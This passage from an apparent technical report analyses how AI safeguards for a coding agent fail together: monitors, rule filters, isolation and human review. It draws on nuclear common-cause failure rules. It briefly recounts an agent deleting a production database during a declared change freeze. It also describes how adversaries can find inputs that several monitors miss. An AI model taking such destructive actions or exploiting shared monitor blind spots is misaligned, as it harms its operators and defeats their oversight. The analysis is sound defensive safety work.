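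Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which limits how well their results apply to monitors. Two models can give different wrong answers to an exam question, but two monitors that wrongly allow an action always make the same mistake. The studies are also from 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. Yang's 2026 measurements include more recent models and show correlations between 0.33 and 0.60 when "review" counted as a miss.

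Similarity may also matter between a monitor and the agent it watches, as in Claude Code, where both are Claude models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The study tested the grading of exam answers rather than the monitoring of an agent's commands, so the effect on a monitor could be larger or smaller. But a company that wants independent monitors should test them against the agent's mistakes as well as against each other.

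### A lower bound that needs no labels

Most of these measurements require someone to label which verdicts were wrong. A company has such labels for its test actions but not for most of its agent's everyday actions. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some shared errors without labels.

In one test, two models each judge a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Checking for this error doesn't require doing the arithmetic. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

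In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the lower bound is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim. That answer is wrong but consistent, so without labels it looks the same as a correct one.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot give a better lower bound without further assumptions. The corresponding upper bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim, which is usually too high to be useful. A lower bound near zero does not show that the models share few errors, because models that answer consistently produce few contradictions however many errors they share.

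On the models' plain answers, the method found 71% to 98% of false agreement across four sets of claims. But many of the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the method found 30% to 78%. On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify without labels that at least 2% to 11% were false.

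The coding company could try this by asking two monitors whether a command is safe to run and, separately, whether it is dangerous. If both monitors answered yes to both questions, they would share an error, though the company wouldn't know whether it was a miss or a false alarm. The company would also have to define "safe" and "dangerous" so that every command was exactly one of the two, since the bound doesn't hold otherwise.

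Gorbett and colleagues also looked for a way to find shared errors that leave no contradiction. They took the claims that two probes both accepted and selected the 10% on which either probe was least certain. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. A company could use a similar measure of uncertainty to choose which approved commands a person should review. However, probes need access to a model's internal activity, which vendors of closed models don't usually give their customers.

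### Three meanings of "failing together"

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a chat model and used automated adversaries to try to get harmful answers from it. They point out that researchers use "failing together" to mean three different quantities.

| Quantity | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request | Can an adversary who adapts to each safeguard separately get the same request past both? |
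| Shared failure on an input | The exact input | Do both safeguards miss this input? |
| Failure of the assembled set | Nothing | How often does an adversary who adapts to the whole set get past it? |

The joint miss rate in the previous section and Yang's results both measure shared failure on an input. The three quantities are not interchangeable. For example, an adversary might get the same request past two safeguards by using a different method on each, even though each safeguard would have caught the method that defeated the other. Yang compares the correlations between monitors with figures from an earlier version of this study, but those figures measured shared vulnerability, so the similarity doesn't mean much.

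Alotaibi and Ahmed found no clear evidence that the safeguards themselves made attacks succeed on the same requests. They first ran the same adversary several times against the model with no safeguards, and its successes on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. Overlap between two safeguards could be attributed to the safeguards only if their correlation exceeded that figure. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.65, but the three estimates behind the 0.62 differed from each other by more than 0.03.

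The safeguards' correlation of about 0.6 is high, and measures of all seven together were also far from what independence would give, so this result doesn't show that the safeguards are independent. The experiment could not establish whether their design contributed to the correlation.

The figures were also misleading when the safeguards were tested on identical inputs. Two safeguards blocked none of the 800 inputs, so each had a correlation of exactly 1 with the other and with having no safeguard. The correlation between the two could be mistaken for evidence that they shared every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model too. For the coding company, this means switching off every safeguard in an isolated copy of its systems and recording which actions would have done harm.

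The safeguards did worse together than the separate tests suggested. One of them, a model that classifies requests and answers, was so much stronger than the rest that the researchers also tested the other six without it. When the adversary faced each of those six separately, about 47% of requests got past all of them. When it faced the six together, 57% got through. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining all six still helped, but none of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

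The safeguards also interfered with ordinary use. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the model 100 harmless requests with each safeguard in place separately, and at least one safeguard caused a refusal in 60 cases. With all seven in place, 83 requests failed, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or how it responds, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the estimated failure rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%. Some of these refusals came from the model itself, which refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second without any safeguards.

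A company can't calculate the overall false alarm rate of its safeguards from their individual rates, just as it can't find the overall miss rate by multiplying individual miss rates. If it tested the safeguards only one at a time, it might deploy a set that raised so many false alarms that engineers would start looking for ways to turn it off.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two small, older models and single requests to a chatbot, with no agents or tools. The second model refuses much more readily, and the adversary succeeded against it so rarely that several comparisons were uninformative. The exact figures probably don't apply to the coding company, but the reasons separate tests gave misleading results could easily apply there.

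### Results with and without an adversary

Yang tested a fixed set of 560 dangerous actions that did not change in response to the safeguards. Seven got past both the filter and a monitor, for an average joint miss rate of 1.3%. But an adversary doesn't have to choose from that set at random. Someone who found one of those seven, or another action that both safeguards miss, could keep using it until the company noticed. He might succeed nearly every time, even if the average were a tenth as high. A low average therefore puts no upper limit on an adversary's success rate, as Yang also warns.

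In the experiments with chat models, how well a safeguard worked depended greatly on the adversary. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attempts by one adversary and 19% by another, although the second evaluated only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. With its settings unchanged, a different safeguard blocked every input of one kind and none of another. A company that had tested against only one adversary could have relied on the wrong safeguard.

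Engineers who model coincident failures generally assume that the demands on a system follow a fixed, possibly unknown, pattern. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this assumption fails when an adversary can see what the safeguards have in common and choose inputs accordingly. They suggest reporting the adversary and the protected model with every figure, and treating results against a weak adversary as an upper limit on the diversity a company can expect.

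Tests with an adversary don't replace tests without one. The coding company's main worry is an agent that misunderstands an instruction without trying to get past any safeguard. A realistic sample of the agent's own mistakes is the better test for that hazard, and an adversary's success rate would probably overstate the risk. If the agent also reads web pages or messages from strangers, someone could try to steer it on purpose, so the company would need the adversary's success rate as well. It should list the two hazards separately because they may need different limits and safeguards.

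### Hard cases or shared origins

Monitors may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any monitor to judge, or because the monitors inherited the same flaw. Several of these studies estimated how much of the overlap comes from difficulty, and the estimates range from almost none to most of it.

| Study | How it measures difficulty | What difficulty explains |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | How many of the other safeguards miss the action | 32% to 62% of the monitors' excess joint misses |
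| Kohli | How much people disagree about the item | 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | How often the request succeeds against the unprotected model | 71% of the correlation on one model, 34% on the other |

Much of the disagreement comes from the second column, where Kohli judges difficulty by what people find hard and Yang by what other safeguards find hard. Suppose every language model has learned from the same websites that a certain destructive command is routine. People who know the command is dangerous would find this case easy, so Kohli's method would attribute the misses to the models. Yang's method would count the case as hard because the other monitors miss it too, so it can't distinguish a flaw that all the models share from real difficulty.

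Small changes to the method affect the results. With "review" counted as a miss, Yang's figure was 62% when the two remaining monitors set the standard and 48% when the rule filter was added. The filter's failures are a poor guide to what is hard for monitors, so including it made the measure less accurate. When Kohli sorted items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three, the share explained rose from 7% to 13.5%. Yang concludes that the data can't settle the question and that the unexplained part doesn't prove a shared flaw.

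Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty didn't explain the trend towards similar mistakes. They have not established what does. Switching to a different model architecture seemed unlikely to make the mistakes much less similar.

Comparing vendors doesn't fully explain the overlap either. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 between them, which suggests that origin accounts for some of the overlap. The rest could come from hard cases, or from things nearly all developers share, such as training data taken from the same parts of the internet. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one such respect, which is expensive, and none of these studies did it.

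Kohli estimated that a panel of ten human labellers would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. The human estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable, and labelling sentences is a different job from approving commands. But if the estimate is roughly right, many of the items that models get wrong together are hard for models in particular, and a human reviewer who actually reads the command could catch misses that another AI monitor would repeat.

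## When two safeguards should count as one

The US definition of a single failure leaves unclear whether a design flaw built into two pumps counts as one failure or two. The same question applies to a flaw shared by two monitors built on related models, and the answer can determine whether a deployment meets the single-failure criterion.

Suppose a company has three safeguards: a rule filter that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and two monitors that each miss 10.5%. These figures come from Yang, whose two monitors were both Claude models. The company accepts a joint miss rate of up to 2% after any single failure. This deployment would exceed the earlier limit of 0.5% whether the company counted the monitors as one safeguard or two. Suppose also that the two models could share a defect that makes both approve everything. This is an assumption, as Yang did not observe such a defect.

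The company could count in four ways:

- Under a shared-component rule, a component that can fail and everything built on it make up one single failure.
- Under a separate-assessment rule, the company leaves shared design defects out of the single-failure count and judges them in another analysis. US nuclear regulators do this for digital systems.
- Under a beta-factor rule, both monitors stay in the count, but the company discounts them for the share of their misses that has a common cause.
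- Under a measurement rule, only the measured joint miss rate matters, however the safeguards are built.

| What fails | Shared component | Separate assessment | Beta factor | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 10.5%, fail | 1.1%, pass | 1.5%, pass, or 5.2%, fail | 5.2%, fail |
| One monitor | 1.4%, pass | 1.4%, pass | 1.4%, pass | 1.3% or 1.6%, pass |
| A defect in both monitors | 13.4%, fail | Judged separately | Part of the discount | Not measured |

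In the first three columns, the company multiplies the miss rates of whatever it regards as independent. The two beta-factor results use different estimates of the factor. The measured result for the loss of one monitor depends on which monitor is left, so there are two.

### Everything built on a shared component

To apply the shared-component rule, the company needs a complete table of what each safeguard depends on. If both monitors depend on the same model, a defect in that model disables both, leaving only the filter, which lets through 13.4% of dangerous actions, almost seven times the limit. If the filter fails instead and the two monitors count as one safeguard, the company must assume they let through 10.5%, the rate for a single monitor, which is also over the limit.

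Designers can apply this rule without estimating how likely the defect is or having seen it in a test. This matters for monitors because any vendor update can introduce a new defect.

Nuclear reviewers use a similar idea. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of digital control systems, lets applicants divide a system into "blocks". A block is a piece of equipment or software whose internal failures, including design defects, won't credibly spread beyond it. If several functions use the same block, one failure inside it can defeat them all. When one block fails, reviewers may assume that sufficiently different blocks keep working. A base model could be a block, and so could instructions that two monitors share.

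The rule can be too strict, since the second monitor in the example gets no credit even though it catches 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that the first one misses. It can also be too lenient, because two safeguards that share nothing on the list get full credit for independence. A company that looked only for shared components would probably have counted one of Yang's pairs, a monitor from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, as two independent layers. When "review" counted as a miss, the pair was equivalent to only 1.26 independent layers, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.45.

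### How US regulators treat design defects in software

American regulators worried about shared design flaws before they had much software to review. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could affect redundant parts in the same way. Applications with digital protection systems began to arrive in the 1970s. These systems made the problem harder, because identical copies of a program in every redundant channel contain the same mistakes, and most programs are too complex to test completely.

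The NRC's staff proposed a policy in April 1993, and the commissioners approved it with changes that July. NRC slides for a later consultation reproduce the policy's four points. Applicants had to assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity. They had to analyse each possible shared failure against each event in the plant's safety analysis. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, "a diverse means" had to perform that function or a different one, and the applicant had to document why the same failure was unlikely to affect the diverse means. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that were independent of the safety computers.

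The commissioners also classed these failures as "beyond design-basis events", meaning events that are possible but too unlikely for a plant's main design analysis. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. The backup didn't have to be safety-grade equipment, as long as it was good enough for the job. Under this policy, the NRC approved digital protection systems for plants including Oconee and Diablo Canyon.

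The policy lasted thirty years with few changes. In 2009 the staff reaffirmed it after an industry paper proposed using risk information to remove the need for diverse backup systems. In 2021 new guidance allowed simpler analyses for less important equipment, but it still called for a diverse backup if a shared defect in the most important systems could disable a safety function.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the agency's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to relax this requirement by letting applicants use risk estimates to show that a diverse automatic backup was unnecessary. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted the same flexibility for the manual controls. The staff disagreed because operators couldn't take over from a failed computer without independent manual controls.

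In its letter on *SECY-22-0076*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022) found the proposal reasonable and asked the commissioners to make clear that any unchanged part of the 1993 policy still applied. The committee's examples of failures that software introduces included a processor that locks up silently.

The commissioners approved the proposal in May 2023, with edits. The staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a shared failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant. The commissioners changed "may" to "must", as NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows. They also let applicants propose another approach to the manual controls if the plant would be just as safe. A diverse backup is still required if the shared failure is risk significant and the applicant can't show that other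 measures are adequate.

The 2024 guidance puts this policy into practice and resolves the question about the two pumps by separating design defects from other shared causes. Failures that cascade from one random fault, such as one in a shared resource, still fall under the single-failure criterion, while the separate assessment covers hidden design defects. On this reading, a vendor outage or an error in a shared settings file would be a single failure for the company, but a flaw in the base model would not.

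### What counts as adequate diversity

The NRC lets an applicant stop considering a shared defect if the applicant shows enough diversity inside the system. Its conditions can be adapted fairly easily to a pair of monitors.

| Condition for the parts of a digital system | Possible equivalent for two monitors |
|---|---|
| Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone | Each monitor meets the company's limit by itself |
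| The parts don't rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same defect | The monitors use different models and instructions, and tests show different misses |
| No shared resource or engineering tool can defeat both parts | The monitors have separate vendors, credentials and update scripts |
| Each part is reliable and available when needed | Each monitor works during tasks that touch production |
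| Periodic checks confirm that each part still works | The company regularly sends each monitor commands that it should block |

The company fails the first condition immediately. With a limit of 2%, neither monitor is good enough alone, and neither is the filter.

An applicant can also rely on testing, but only for very simple designs. The tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. A language model monitor accepts almost any text, so nobody could test it this thoroughly.

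If the defect remains possible, the applicant can cite a diverse backup outside the system. An operator may serve as this backup if a human-factors evaluation shows that the required action is feasible and reliable. The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment the defect could affect. For the company, this would mean a reviewer who can stop a command after both monitors have approved it, and who can understand the command without relying on the monitors' model.

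Two other routes depend on consequences. The applicant can show the plant stays within radiation limits despite the defect. If the defect coincides with a disturbance expected during the plant's life, any release must stay within 10% of the dose guideline. For a rarer accident, the limit is the full guideline. Alternatively, the applicant can assume the defect is certain to occur and calculate how much risk it adds. The defect is not risk significant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release by less than one in ten million per year.

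In the separate assessment, the analyst often still assumes that the defect has happened, as under the shared-component rule, but judges the result against a different limit, so the defect is not exempt. If the company adopts only the single-failure part of this arrangement, it gets the passes in the table without doing the assessment that is supposed to justify them.

Suppose the company does the calculation, using the earlier figure of ten dangerous deletions a year. With all three safeguards working, at most 1.3% get through, or about one table every eight years. With both monitors defeated, 13.4% get through, which is more than one table a year. That increase is significant, so the company would need another safeguard.

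The nuclear division also fits language models poorly, because their shared failures can be frequent. The guidance puts single failures in the main analysis because they are "likely to occur during the life of the plant", whereas the commissioners considered shared software failures too unlikely to include. Yang's two monitors both missed 29 of 560 dangerous actions while working normally, so by the NRC's reasoning these errors belong in the main count. The separate assessment is better suited to rare defects that tests haven't revealed, such as one that makes both monitors approve everything.

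### Discounting with a beta factor

The beta factor lets the company count two monitors as more than one but less than two. In the common-shock model, a beta factor of 0.05, the top of the IEC 61508 range mentioned earlier, gives the two monitors a joint miss rate of 1.5%, so the company passes when the filter fails. A beta factor of 0.46, which fits Yang's measurements, gives 5.2%, so the company does not pass.

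The deployment no longer passes once the factor rises just above 0.1. The machinery checklist described earlier assigns 0.1 to the lowest-scoring equipment, so even with the checklist's worst score, this deployment would have barely passed, at 1.95%. The method may still be sound, but a company can't borrow the factor from another industry.

Nuclear regulators have had trouble estimating the probability of shared failures in their own industry. Dorman wrote that experience with digital systems was "insufficient to establish confidence in quantifying the probability" of such failures. The NRC staff therefore would not approve a numerical argument that a design technique had made them less likely in the most important equipment. The staff preferred a bounding calculation, which replaces the unknown probability with a deliberately high one. The NRC's consultation slides from that year list the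 treatment of beta factors as an open question. In June 2026, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a study by Idaho National Laboratory, still described common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as challenges.

An AI company is in a better position, because it can run thousands of test actions through two monitors in an afternoon. Those tests measure the monitors' joint miss rate directly, so the company doesn't need the beta factor to calculate it. The factor is mainly useful for pairs the company hasn't tested yet, for example when it is choosing which monitor to buy. The company should then use a high value, as the nuclear staff do.

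### A scale of shared components

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scale that could supply such a value. It is one of their three measures of an AI auditor's independence, and it grades how much the auditor shares components with the system it audits. It also works for a pair of safeguards. The last column of the table shows the joint miss rate of two safeguards that each miss 10.5%, calculated from the beta factor that Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for each grade.

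| Grade | What the two have in common | Assumed beta factor | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| 1 | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | 7.5% |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 5.2% |
| 3 | No learned component, and each has its own data path | 0.05 | 1.5% |

Grade 3 also requires the developers to disclose what each system is built from, in a form that others can verify. A fixed rule-based check or an ensemble of models from different vendors can qualify. The pair would meet the 2% limit only at this grade.

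Most of these beta factors are assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived 0.46 from Kohli's panel of nine models, but had to assume a miss rate of 10%. They chose 0.05 from the engineering standard. They also tried a less favourable assumption for grade 3, in which the rule-based check helps only with the faults it was written to catch. For everything else, they kept the beta factor at 0.46.

Yang's measurements allow a rough check of the scale. The two Claude monitors were different models from one company, and Yang ran them through the same coding tool, so they would probably get grade 1. The scale predicts a joint miss rate of 7.5% for that grade, but Yang measured 5.2%, the rate it predicts for grade 2. Since Yang also found about as much overlap between monitors from different companies, the difference between grades 1 and 2 may be smaller than the scale implies. The step to a rule-based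 check looks more realistic. The filter caught 85% or 88% of the dangerous actions that a Claude monitor missed, depending on the monitor, and the assumed value for grade 3 implies about 86%.

A rule filter doesn't automatically get the top grade. If the filter and the monitor receive commands through the same connector, and it cuts off long commands, both may approve a harmless beginning without seeing the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example of this kind of fault, in which a provider of verification tools had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses from its measurements because it might have read only part of their content. They also point out that whoever wrote the check and whoever configured the agent may have misunderstood the task in the same way, and a software inventory would not list that mistake.

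If a vendor won't disclose what a system is built from, the grade can't be higher than 1, because "unknown is not independent". The disclosure has to describe what is actually running, including the model version and the rules that have loaded, since the name in a settings file may not match. When Yang requested a model called deepseek-chat, all 1,638 replies came from one called deepseek-v4-flash.

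In the example, if the monitor's origin were undisclosed, the company would have to assume a joint miss rate of at least 7.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this rule as a conservative default, though they expect vendors to contest it. It seems reasonable to let the company replace the assumed figure with a measured one for ordinary misses. The assumption should stand for hidden defects, because no number of test actions can show that two undisclosed models aren't the same model with different instructions.

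In nuclear regulation, a 2010 NRC report included a method for calculating how much diversity a system has. According to the 2024 guidance, nobody has benchmarked the method, so it should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. The four grades should not be the sole basis either until someone has tested them on many pairs of safeguards.

### Relying on the measured joint miss rate

A measured joint miss rate includes overlap from every cause, so the company doesn't need to know how the vendors built their models.

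The test shows that the two monitors miss too many dangerous actions if the filter fails. Of 560 dangerous actions, 29 got past both monitors, and the 95% interval, about 3.5% to 7.4%, is entirely above the 2% limit. The passing results are less certain. With one monitor lost, the filter and the remaining monitor missed seven or nine actions, depending on which monitor remained. The intervals are 0.5% to 2.6% and 0.7% to 3.0%, so either pair's true miss rate could be above the limit. Even for the better pair, the company would need more than 1,300 test actions, with misses at the same rate, to bring the top of the interval down to 2%.

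One of these passes also depends on a reviewer being available. When Yang counted "review" as a miss, the filter and Claude Haiku together missed 14 of the 560 actions, or 2.5%, while the filter and Claude Opus still missed only seven. Without a reviewer to handle referrals, the company can therefore tolerate losing Haiku but not Opus, although both monitors have the same 10.5% miss rate when a reviewer is available.

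The source of the test actions matters too. On the collection the developers had used to tune the filter, no dangerous action got past both the filter and any one of the monitors. On the unfamiliar collection, between one and seven of the 87 dangerous actions (1.1% to 8.0%) got past both, depending on the monitor and the scoring.

A more basic weakness is that the measurement covers only the conditions during the test. If both monitors were working then, the result doesn't show whether an update next month could disable both. A company that relied only on measured rates could run two copies of an excellent model, record few joint misses and never consider what happens if the model goes wrong.

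The company should therefore apply the shared-component rule to the grid to find D(f), the safeguards that failure f removes, and use tests to measure the joint miss rate of the safeguards that remain. The example fails the criterion in both cases, with a joint miss rate of 5.2% after the loss of the filter and 13.4% after a defect in both monitors. If the company thinks the defect is too unlikely to include in the main count, it can follow the nuclear practice and judge it separately, but it has to set a second limit beforehand and show that the system meets it.

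### Do all language models count as one?

An obvious objection to the shared-component rule is that it could count ten monitors from ten vendors as one safeguard. Developers train their language models on much of the same public text, so if training data is a component, every monitor shares it.

The criterion concerns failures, and a similarity between two safeguards is not in itself a failure. Shared training data, for example, is only a similarity, but it can leave many models with the same false belief about a dangerous command. The company can name that failure, test which monitors have it and put those monitors in the same D(f). If similarity alone were enough, the rule would have no clear limit. Human reviewers have often read the same manuals, and nobody would treat all programmers as one person, even though Knight and Leveson's programmers made identical mistakes without sharing any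 code.

Yang's second monitor caught about half of the dangerous actions that the first one missed, so the measurements don't support counting all monitors as one safeguard either.

The objection is right about hidden defects, though. Buying from a different vendor did little to reduce overlap in Yang's tests, and no test can rule out a weakness that most language models share. A single event might expose such a weakness. If an attacker found a text that misled many models, sending it would be one event, and the loss of every monitor would be one failure.

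The company can allow for this while still counting its monitors' test results. It adds a row to its table for the case where every safeguard that relies on a language model approves the action, including any reviewer who sees only a model-written summary. The remaining safeguards then have to meet the limit. In the example, only the filter remains, and it lets through 13.4%. Adding monitors from other vendors would not change that figure, so the company needs a better filter or another safeguard that works without a language model.

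## Combining rule filters, isolation, model-based monitors and human review

If adding another language model as a monitor would help too little, the company has to add a different kind of safeguard, such as rule filters, isolation or human review. These fail for different reasons than a monitor does, but they can still miss almost everything the monitor misses.

### What each kind of safeguard misses

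| Safeguard | Usual reason it fails | What it often shares with the others | Hazards it can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | Nobody wrote a rule for this command | The policy, and the program that delivers the commands | Harm that depends on what the user wanted |
| Isolation | Someone left a route open or configured it wrongly | Credentials and network settings | Misuse of whatever the agent is allowed to reach |
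| Model-based monitor | The model takes a vague instruction as permission | The agent's base model, and the user's messages | Harm that depends on facts missing from its input |
| Human review | The reviewer approves out of habit or can't interpret the command | The monitor's verdicts and summaries | Actions that come too fast or too often to read |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs are the best source of independence for AI-written software, because they don't come from the same training as the model that wrote it. But their coverage is limited. For example, a rule can detect a command that deletes a table, but not whether the customer wanted the records deleted.

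Isolation works best when it makes the harm impossible or reversible. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a declared freeze on changes. The data was restored from a snapshot, a stored copy of the database. Afterwards the vendor separated development data from production data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these measures depends on recognising a dangerous command. A snapshot can't undo a leak of customer records, though, so the company has to choose safeguards for each hazard on its list.

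A monitor's limits depend on what its designers let it read. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to withholding tool output from Claude Code's monitor. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't distinguish a job identifier the agent looked up from one it made up.

Safeguards can also become less independent when one is given another's verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

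True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so the coding company would probably lose little by hiding the filter's "allow" verdicts from its monitor. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, but a second model gained only about half that, and its gain wasn't statistically significant.

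### Different, but also competent

A second safeguard is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Catching half of those misses halves the joint miss rate, while catching 5% barely changes it, even if the two safeguards have very different designs.

Anthropic published a test in August 2026 that shows how little a safeguard can add just by being different from the others. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an AI agent. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while a monitor blocked 937 of them (89%).

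The monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, so using both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.09, far below the 0.43 between Yang's two monitors. Choosing safeguards by correlation alone would favor the human reviewer, but Yang's second monitor caught about half of what the first one missed. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different commands.

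Radpour (2026) argues for combining people with imperfect AI in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a laboratory worker spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 70%, the two together miss 6%, assuming their misses are independent. Radpour notes that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the machine. In Anthropic's test, however, independence would have lowered the miss rate only to 9.5%. The bigger problem was how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

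A safeguard's competence also depends on the cases it faces. Yang's rule filter complemented a monitor very well on familiar commands, but much less well on commands that its rules didn't target. The company should collect the dangerous commands that its present safeguards miss and test each candidate on those, because a candidate's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will do on them.

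### Simple guards around a complex system

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an approach that predates most of today's agents. Engineers surround the AI with a guard simple enough to verify by conventional methods, rather than trying to show that the AI itself is trustworthy. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while ordinary navigation software checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it doesn't.

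The guard needs accurate information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a self-driving car's main system fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same picture of the road will miss her too. The coding company would have this problem if its guard protected the live database but relied on the agent to identify it.

A guard with its own simple sensors avoids the problem, but it may respond crudely, for example by braking hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second AI-based system that handles most dangerous situations more gently, so the simple guard seldom has to act. Similarly, nuclear plants have a limitation system designed to keep the reactor within safe bounds before the shutdown system is needed.

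Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to estimate how often both AI systems fail by multiplying their failure rates, since some situations are hard for every system and no feasible amount of testing could confirm that their failures are independent.

This design suits a coding agent better than a car. The database account suggested earlier, which has no permission to delete tables, is such a guard, and an engineer can check it by trying to delete a table. But the design relies on the guard having almost no faults, whereas the single-failure criterion requires designers to assume that it has failed. The remaining safeguards therefore still have to meet the limit if an administrator gives the account too many permissions.

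### Voting among varied models

Byzantine fault tolerance is a method from distributed computing for reaching a correct decision when some computers fail in arbitrary ways, including sending different answers to different recipients. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes applying it to AI models that vote on each decision.

To tolerate f faulty models, the system needs at least 3f + 1 models in total. With N models, the system can't wait for more than N − f replies, because the faulty models may never reply. But the models that haven't replied may only be slow, so up to f of the replies received may come from faulty ones. That leaves N − 2f correct replies, which must outnumber the f faulty ones, so N must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one faulty model takes four models, three of which must agree, and tolerating two takes seven.

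With four models, the design copes well with an outage or one tampered model. The guarantee no longer holds if a second model fails, even if both fail for the same reason. DeVadoss and Artzt therefore recommend models with different designs, training data and vendors, but they don't measure whether this makes the models' errors independent.

Suppose the company uses four monitors that each miss 10.5% of dangerous commands, and a command needs approval from three of them. If the misses are independent, 0.43% of dangerous commands get through, just within the 0.5% limit. With the same four monitors, 4.9% get through under the common-shock model fitted to Yang's pair and 6.7% under the hard-cases model, both well over the limit.

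Majority voting may also be the wrong rule for a safeguard. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. It would do so even if the fifth module were right. For an irreversible deletion, the company could let any one monitor block the command. Under the hard-cases model, four monitors would then miss 2.5% instead of 6.7%, but they would raise more false alarms.

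Voting still helps when errors are correlated. Ghanem cites a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment that used 48 programs written by coding agents, in which majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Ghanem also cites a study in which combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given.

### Layers that each check something different

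In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single checkpoint can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The first of their three layers checks a plan against the user's instructions and policy. The second checks whether the system has been approved for current conditions. The third monitors the action as it happens and corrects or stops it.

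Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to visit three rooms. The first layer rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest hours. The second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor. For the coding agent, the layers might check whether the engineer asked for a deletion, whether the agent is connected to the live database, and whether the command is deleting more rows than expected.

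Each layer has a stated probability of working, given that the layer before it worked. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three layers work is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not the layers fail independently. For example, if each probability is 99%, all three layers work at least 97% of the time.

The bound applies to layers that are all necessary. As Bensalem and colleagues say, strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another. If the second layer wrongly identifies the agent's database as a test database, the other two may not block the deletion. The three-layer architecture can therefore still fail the single-failure criterion, so the company would need a backup for each check.

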